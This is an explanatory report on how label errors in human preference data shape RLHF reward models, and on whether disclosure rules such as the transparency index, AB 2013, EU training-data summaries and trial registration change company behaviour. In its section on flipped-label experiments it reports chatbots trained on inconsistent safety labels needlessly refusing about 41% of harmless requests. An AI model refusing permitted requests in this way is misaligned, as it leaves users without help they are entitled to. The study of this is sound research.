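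Apparent errors are most common where the two responses are close. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each, then sorted the pairs by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses. GPT-4 matched the recorded label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, but less than half the time in the fifth with the narrowest. The reward model was trained on the same labels, so some pairs may have looked close because their labels were wrong. Repeat labelling could show which pairs people really disagree on, but Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the split on a fairly close pair to within 10 points takes 81 to 97 labels.

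Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently individual annotators rated similar items. In PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations, they counted an inconsistency when one person's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, which happened in 19.9% of 683 cases. One annotator scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, a person's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

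Removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This is not an error rate, because the remaining annotators could be wrong instead, and removing people at random would also change some close votes. More worryingly, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so their mistakes would not cancel out.

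AI annotators can fail unevenly too. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B classify 200 prompts as a first step towards safety labels. It returned unusable answers for eight (4%), all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. A low overall failure rate can therefore hide failures on the prompts a crisis line would depend on.

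### How random errors weaken a preference

Suppose that a share $p$ of careful annotators would prefer response A to response B, and that each label then has a chance $e$ of flipping. A label for A can arise in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. The share of labels for A is therefore

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model trained in the usual way learns $p'$, the share of labels that favour a response, instead of $p$, the share of careful annotators who prefer it. If 90% of careful annotators prefer response A to response B and 15% of labels are flipped, only 78% of the labels favour A. The gap between the model's scores for A and B then falls from $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2.20$ to $\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}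 = 1.27$.

The order survives, as a rearrangement of the formula makes clear:

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If fewer than half the labels flip, $1-2e$ is positive, so a response that most careful annotators prefer still ranks higher. The table gives the reward gap at several error rates.

| Careful annotators who prefer A | No errors | 5% flipped | 15% flipped | 30% flipped |
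|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.82 | 1.27 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.77 | 1.68 | 0.83 |

Random errors weaken nearly unanimous preferences the most. At a 15% error rate, a preference shared by 60% of people keeps about 70% of its reward gap, but one shared by 99% keeps only 37%. No gap can exceed 1.73 at that rate, however strong the preference. Almost everyone would prefer a chatbot to withhold a suicide method, but a reward model trained on these labels would learn only a moderately strong preference for withholding it.

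RLHF balances the reward against a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's starting point, so a smaller reward gap changes the chatbot less. The developer could lower the penalty to compensate, but that would strengthen trivial preferences as well as serious ones, and the gaps for the serious ones have shrunk more.

A developer can partly make up for random errors by collecting more labels. When people are almost evenly split between two responses, finding out which one they prefer takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as it would without errors, where $e$ is the error rate. That is roughly twice as many at a 15% error rate and six times as many at 30%. On this measure, 300,000 comparisons with 15% random errors are about as informative as 147,000 without errors, which might still be enough.

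### How errors in one direction can reverse it

Collecting more labels does not help when the errors consistently favour one kind of answer. Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer a short answer to a long one if they judged carefully, but 30% of that group choose the long one because it looks more thorough. Then 18% of the labels are wrong, 42% favour the short answer, and the reward model scores the long one higher by 0.32. If 18% of labels were instead flipped at random, 56% would favour the short answer, and the reward model would score it higher by 0.26. An auditor would report the same error rate in both cases, but one chatbot would learn to give long answers and the other short ones.

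*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that in OpenAI's first attempt to train a summariser on human feedback, the annotators liked summaries that copied text from the original, and the researchers often disagreed with them. The resulting model copied heavily, and the researchers thought its summaries were fairly poor even though the annotators thought they were good.

The later project had much better agreement, but its model still learned to write longer summaries. After adjusting for length, people preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones roughly 65% of the time, about five percentage points less than before the adjustment. Whether those five points reflect an error depends on whether the extra length was useful.

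NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data has a smaller imbalance of this kind. Annotators preferred the second response 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may favour whatever they read last. A developer could tell these explanations apart by showing annotators some pairs in both orders.

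### Experiments with flipped labels

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and a dataset of summaries, after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the preference labels. GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often the trained model won, first with ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) and then with a version that corrects for flipped labels.

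| Model and data | DPO, 0% flipped | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | Corrected, 0% flipped | Corrected, 20% | Corrected, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, conversations | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Llama, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |
| Qwen, conversations | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% | 83.4% | 81.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% | 84.6% | 83.0% | 71.3% |

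With ordinary DPO, flipping 20% of the labels lowered scores by 5 to 9 points, and flipping 40% lowered them by 16 to 19. The datasets also contained errors before the researchers flipped anything. If 15% of the original labels were already wrong, as the Google audit's estimate would suggest for the conversations, the true error rates were about 15% with no flipping, 29% with 20% flipped and 43% with 40% flipped. At 43%, only 57% of the labels favour the better response, yet all four models still beat their untrained versions more often than not.

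Reward models varied more in how much wrong labels affected them. Wang, Liu and colleagues had each one choose the best of 20 responses, then compared its choice with the untrained chatbot's default response. On conversations, flipping 20% of labels lowered the Llama reward model's win rate by less than two points and the Qwen model's by about eight. With 40% flipped, the Qwen model's choices beat the default response only 43.9% of the time, so users would have been better off without the reward model.

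The corrected version reverses the formula. If 78% of labels favour A and 15% are random flips, then $(0.78 - 0.15)/(1 - 0.30)$ recovers the original 90%. The developer has to guess the error rate, though in theory a guess that is somewhat too high still works. A label audit is directly useful here because it can inform that guess. Correction also makes the error rate alone a poor guide to quality, because both Llama models did better with correction and 40% of labels flipped than with ordinary DPO and no labels flipped.

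*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes another correction method, which gives suspicious labels less weight. Models trained this way on flipped labels beat models trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped ones, at every flip rate tested. The method worked even though at most half of the labels it flagged as suspicious had actually been flipped. A reward model scored the results, so people might judge them differently.

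A label can also be wrong because neither response is clearly better. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) separates correct labels, flipped labels and pairs with no clear winner. It trains the model towards the first, against the second and in neither direction for the third. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, its responses beat those of ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. Results varied, though, and on prompts from HH-RLHF it won 65% of comparisons with one model but only 46% with another. An auditor who counted every pair with no clear winner as an error would group those pairs with flipped labels, even though the two need different treatment.

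A developer that only tests whether its model can predict held-out labels might miss the damage from label errors. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) used extra labels, in which annotators judged which of two preferences was stronger. When the researchers randomized these labels by flipping half of them, the trained models' responses won less often, but one version became slightly better at predicting which response annotators had preferred.

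Nearly all these experiments flip labels at random, the kind of error that the correction methods handle best. Lyu and Rahmani tested a more realistic error by training the same model on 465 safety pairs with two different sets of labels. For the first set, an AI annotator interpreted each prompt once and used that interpretation for every response. For the second, it reinterpreted the prompt with each response, so its interpretation could change. The model trained on the first set refused 40.8% of harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones, about three percentage points less than the model trained on the second. Lyu and Rahmani detected no difference in how often the models refused toxic requests. The results average five training runs, and they call the comparison exploratory. Still, only the labels differed, and users would notice fewer needless refusals.

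### Repairing real errors

Song and colleagues tracked the wrong labels they had found in HH-RLHF during the training of a nine-billion-parameter model. Late in training, the model favoured the recorded choice in 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of the pairs with confirmed errors. It preferred the correct response in most of the mislabelled pairs, presumably because similar pairs with correct labels outnumbered them. This is the best evidence that training averages out some real mistakes. It applies only to errors that conflict with the labels on similar pairs, because if all those pairs shared the same bias, there would be no correct labels to offset it.

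The team then reversed about 2,900 labels, deleted about 970 pairs in which both responses were bad, and retrained the model. Accuracy on a corrected test set rose from 69.2% to 69.8%. On 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed, the original model was right 69% of the time and the best model trained on cleaned data was right 72.5% of the time, a gain of five pairs. In a follow-up with five shorter training runs per version, every model trained on cleaned data scored higher on these pairs than every model trained on the original data, so the improvement is probably real.

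The small gain does not prove that errors are harmless, because the repairs covered less than 2.5% of the training pairs. If 14.9% of the labels were wrong, about five out of six errors remained. Song and colleagues also measured how well the model picked the better of two existing responses, rather than what it would tell a user.

Comparisons between whole datasets show much larger effects. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA report that reward models built on Llama-3-70B and trained on HH-RLHF or two other public datasets scored no more than 60% at telling great responses from good ones, where guessing would score 50%. The same model trained on HelpSteer2 scored over 80%. The team attributes such differences to label quality, but the datasets also have different prompts, responses and rating scales, so label errors may explain only part of the gap.

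### What one error rate would predict

Suppose the imaginary company published the 12% error rate for its safety labels and nothing else. If the errors were random, a reader could work out that a preference held by 90% of careful annotators would look like one held by 80%, and that the reward gap would fall from 2.20 to 1.41. The reader could then expect a weaker push towards safe responses than perfect labels would give, and would have reason for serious concern if the reported rate were 40%.

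A reader could not use the figure to rank two companies with rates of 8% and 12%, because the number of labels, the training method and the auditor's strictness could each outweigh a difference of that size. The effect would also differ by topic: the same 90% preference keeps a gap of 1.82 at the company's 5% error rate for weapons, but only 0.94 at its 22.5% rate for self-harm.

Reporting the direction of the errors would be even more useful. If all 27 of the wrong labels that auditors found on self-harm favoured a curt refusal over a supportive reply, the chatbot would probably learn to turn distressed users away. If 14 were too cautious and 13 too permissive, the chatbot would be less confident but would have no strong lean either way. The auditors have already read every item, so counting the errors in each direction would take almost no extra work.

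These predictions may not hold for commercial chatbots, because the experiments mostly use small open models and public data. Lambert describes the link from data to behaviour as largely unaudited, because outsiders cannot compare what a company told its annotators with what its model learned.

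## Whether disclosure rules change what companies do

The threat of fines has made AI companies publish training-data summaries that many had held back for most of a year. Most of those summaries are vague, and none of the evidence shows that they led anyone to label data more carefully. Voluntary pressure has done less. The best evidence that a disclosure rule can change conduct comes from clinical trials. Companies and universities have had to post trial results since 2008, though they often still don't.

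### Scoring companies on transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to shame AI companies into openness. Researchers at Stanford and other universities list 100 things a company could disclose about its main model, decide whether it has disclosed each one in enough detail, and let the company dispute the draft scores. A company's score is the number of items it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions.

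| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports to the researchers | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 40 |

(The exact 2025 figure is 40.69, so the index's own website gives 41.)

The 2024 jump in scores was partly real. Companies that had to write a report disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it concerned annotation, with several companies stating for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data. But a company that fills in a questionnaire will also score higher than an equally open company whose website was searched by outsiders.

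The fall from 58 to 40 in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter. The 18-point drop therefore doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed. Two other facts suggest that some of the decline was real. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. And AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

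The scores also differ widely between companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about data, labour and computing, possibly because corporate customers ask about these things before signing a contract and people signing up for a chatbot do not. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low rank but see little to gain from a high one.

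Three of the 2025 indicators cover data that people make for a developer. They require the developer to disclose the five largest sources of that data, the instructions given to the people who produced it, and how those people are paid, where they are and what protections they have. No indicator covers how often annotators agreed or how many labels were wrong, so the imaginary company could earn all three points without disclosing its 73% agreement rate or its 12% error rate. As of the December 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, a company gets no credit for publishing an error rate.

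### Model cards and dataset cards in practice

Model cards are voluntary too, and developers often skip them. Only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had a card, according to a large analysis cited in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Developers who wrote one filled in the training section most often. They were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, and an error rate would belong in one of these.

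The moderate effect on downloads mentioned earlier came from an experiment in the same analysis. The researchers themselves wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had thin cards or none. Nobody tested whether developers who write good cards later build better models.

Dataset cards show a similar pattern. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou studied 7,433 of them in 2024 and found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had cards with every suggested section completed, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Good cards may attract users, or developers may document only what people already use. Under either explanation, developers have less reason to document commercial preference data, because outsiders can't download it.

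### What companies filed in California

AB 2013 made voluntary disclosure a legal duty, and the first filings were short. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers every system the company offers in the state in fewer than 300 words. It mentions annotators once, in a list of sources that includes information "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The law requires developers to describe the types of labels used, but OpenAI names none. The company says it cleans data using "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy.

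Anthropic's filing is longer. Johnston quotes much of it in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* and considers it perhaps the best of its kind, though still inadequate. Anthropic lists human preference data and safety data among its four types of data point and mentions data labelling services, which is more than OpenAI does. It does not describe the quality of the labels. It refers readers to its system cards for the dates when it collected public data, but Johnston could not find them in the card for Claude Opus 4.7.

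Johnston also ran the document through an AI-text detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Detectors can be wrong, and a model can write an accurate form. But one argument for documentation is that employees learn about their own data, and behave better, when they have to write it up. That benefit disappears if staff hand the form to a chatbot and nobody looks up the answers. Johnston doubts that anyone at Anthropic learned much from writing this document.

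Smaller companies are generally no more forthcoming. The writing software company QuillBot at least says in *How was your training data acquired* that it has "internal specialists who annotate user data". But Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models, found "almost nothing of interest" in the training data documentation for Inkling, the first open model from the start-up Thinking Machines.

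Early filings also tend to set the standard for later ones. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm analysis, observes that many developers had been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would post and would probably copy their approach. Neither company named any datasets. AB 2013 had not been enforced when those filings appeared, and other companies have no reason to be more specific if no regulator rejects vague answers.

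### Would more detail help?

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Will Orr (2026) agrees that existing summaries are vague, and borrows the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase "transparency theater" for them, but argues that more detail of the same kind would not fix this. A list of what a dataset contains does not explain why the developer included it, and people who want to contest a decision need the reasons. In his account, developers build datasets by trial and error, then document them as though each step had followed neatly from the last, so readers can't see that there were choices to make.

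The objection is strong against AB 2013's twelve categories, which mostly cover what the data contains, but weaker against label figures. An agreement rate of 58% on self-harm results from how people worked, and it raises the question Orr wants asked: why did the company stop at 58%? The rate alone can't settle that question. The company's published entry gives the instructions as "version 4", and a reader would probably learn more from the reasons for abandoning versions 1 to 3 than from the rate.

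However, a company can invent a good reason after the fact, and an outsider has little to test it against, whereas a count of matching labels can be recalculated from the records. Reasons also reveal the trial and error that companies have most cause to keep from rivals. This suggests publishing the counts and letting an inspector ask for the reasons, with access to the old versions of the instructions.

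### Europe before and after the fines

Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a training-data summary, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla searched for summaries throughout that period.

| Date | Summaries found | Models that seemed to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | No count |
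| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

In January, Blankvoort and colleagues found five training data summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Four came from smaller developers such as Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative. The fifth was a Microsoft document that resembled the official template but did not claim to follow it. In March, *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, still listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that had not published one. Open Future, a campaign group, suggested in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that companies were buying time until enforcement began.

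That explanation has held up well. Anthropic dated its summary for Claude Opus 5 to 23 July, ten days before the fines became possible. The August count comes from *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which could find only one Chinese provider with a summary, MiniMax. By December, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had also published summaries, according to the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. Some of the increase must come from new model releases and from better searching, since the documents are often buried in help pages. But neither seems likely to explain how all six leading developers went from no summaries to at least one each.

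The published summaries are often poor. The group scores each one on up to 242 points, such as whether a company has given both its name and its contact details, and converts the result into grades for transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand the document). The best grades go mostly to small, open projects. All 17 graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness.

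These grades deserve some caution. A company that trained only on licensed data has less to disclose, so it can get a high grade more easily. In the original study, one evaluator scored each summary and a second checked the scores, so the lack of recorded disagreements doesn't show that two people scoring independently would agree.

The individual answers are persuasive enough without the grades. Asked whether it had used public data to train Phi-4, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The official template calls for the main domains scraped, but in August the group found no provider that had listed specific websites. Anthropic wrote that its sources included "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net".

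Fixed options on a disclosure form can prevent vague answers. In California, where developers choose their own wording, Anthropic described its training data as "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). The European form offers three size ranges for text, and for Claude Opus 5 Anthropic ticked the highest, more than 10 trillion. The two documents may not cover the same models, but Johnston had already argued that "billions" was far too low. The European form has no separate box for preference data, which Anthropic mentions only as one type of content among many.

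Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to providers on 24 August. Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The AI Accountability Lab adds that the office is also investigating the summaries. If the office makes providers revise answers like ".com, .org, and .net", the next round of summaries will show whether checking improves their quality, as the threat of fines increased their quantity.

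### Clinical trial results

A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of most drug and device trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of finishing. It set the maximum fine at $10,000 a day, which has since risen with inflation.

Clinical trial sponsors at first largely ignored the US law requiring them to post results within a year. In 2015 Monique Anderson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that only 13.4% of 13,327 trials probably covered by the law had met that deadline. A federal rule clarifying which trials counted took effect in 2017. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials due under that rule and found that sponsors had reported results for 41% on time and 64% overall. The two studies selected trials differently, so the comparison is rough, but the clearer rule seems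 to have helped. Compliance then stopped rising, and the government had not fined any sponsors.

Drug companies did better than universities at reporting trial results, even though both faced the same penalty, which was not being imposed. Companies have departments for regulatory paperwork, and they want to stay on good terms with the FDA because it must approve their next product. An AI developer that needs no approval to release a chatbot has less reason to keep a regulator happy.

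Light enforcement worked on most of the sponsors it reached. The FDA had sent dozens of private warning letters by April 2021, when it issued its first public notice of non-compliance, and most recipients later posted their results. But well over a thousand results were missing, far more than a few dozen letters could address.

The register also shows the value of a fixed form. In 2013, Carolina Riveros and colleagues compared the register entries and journal articles for 202 trials. The entries reported serious adverse events completely for 99% of the trials, and the articles did so for 63%. Researchers decide what to put in a journal article, while the register has a table for adverse events, and its staff review each entry before it goes online.

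The closest evidence that disclosure rules lead researchers to run better trials concerns a related duty, registering a trial's main outcome before it starts. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by one US government institute. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only two of the 25 published later, when researchers were registering their trials. The share probably fell because researchers could no longer measure several outcomes and present whichever came out best. Treatments and control groups may also have changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

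This strengthens the case for requiring companies to commit in advance to a measure of annotator agreement and a rule for deleting contested pairs from their alignment data.

### The conditions that seem to matter

| Scheme | Fixed format | Reader who acts on it | Checking | Penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index | Yes, but changed in 2025 | Researchers who publish scores | Yes | A low score | Average rose, then fell |
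| Model cards | Suggested headings | People choosing a model | Little | None | Under half of models had one |
| AB 2013 | Twelve topics, no form | None named | None so far | Possible, unused | Short, vague filings |
| EU summaries | A template, partly tick-boxes | Copyright holders; the AI Office | Just beginning | Fines since August 2026 | Many more summaries, mostly poor |
| US trial results | Required tables | Doctors, researchers and campaigners | Staff review entries | Fines, seldom threatened | 41% on time, 64% in all |

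Five schemes are too few to separate the effects of the conditions, but they suggest what each contributes. A penalty gets the document published, a fixed format stops companies from evading the question, and checking deters them from giving meaningless answers. Whether the disclosure then changes anything depends mostly on whether its readers can use it. OpenAI's filing, for example, has been public for months, but no buyer could use it to choose between two chatbots.

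Figures on labeling would suit a fixed format better than most of what these rules cover. If a form asked for the number of items with two independent labels and the number of those on which the annotators agreed, a company could not answer "a variety of techniques". It could still enter a false number, and the staff of a public register would be able to check only whether the numbers added up.

The size of the penalty also matters. California's possible fine of $2,500 per violation is trivial for a large developer, while the EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Experience with the trial register suggests that even a large fine stops deterring sponsors once they notice that nobody pays it. A regulator with a small budget might do better to write promptly to every company that leaves a field blank than to prepare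 one large case.

A regulator could test whether disclosure rules reduce labelling errors. It could require companies to publish figures for self-harm labels in the first year and add fraud labels in the second, with the same auditors checking both throughout. Suppose the imaginary company's error rate on self-harm fell from 22.5% to 14% in the first year, while its rate on fraud stayed close to 8.5%. The duty to publish would be the obvious explanation, unless the company had moved its best annotators from fraud to self-harm. A rise in fraud errors would suggest this.
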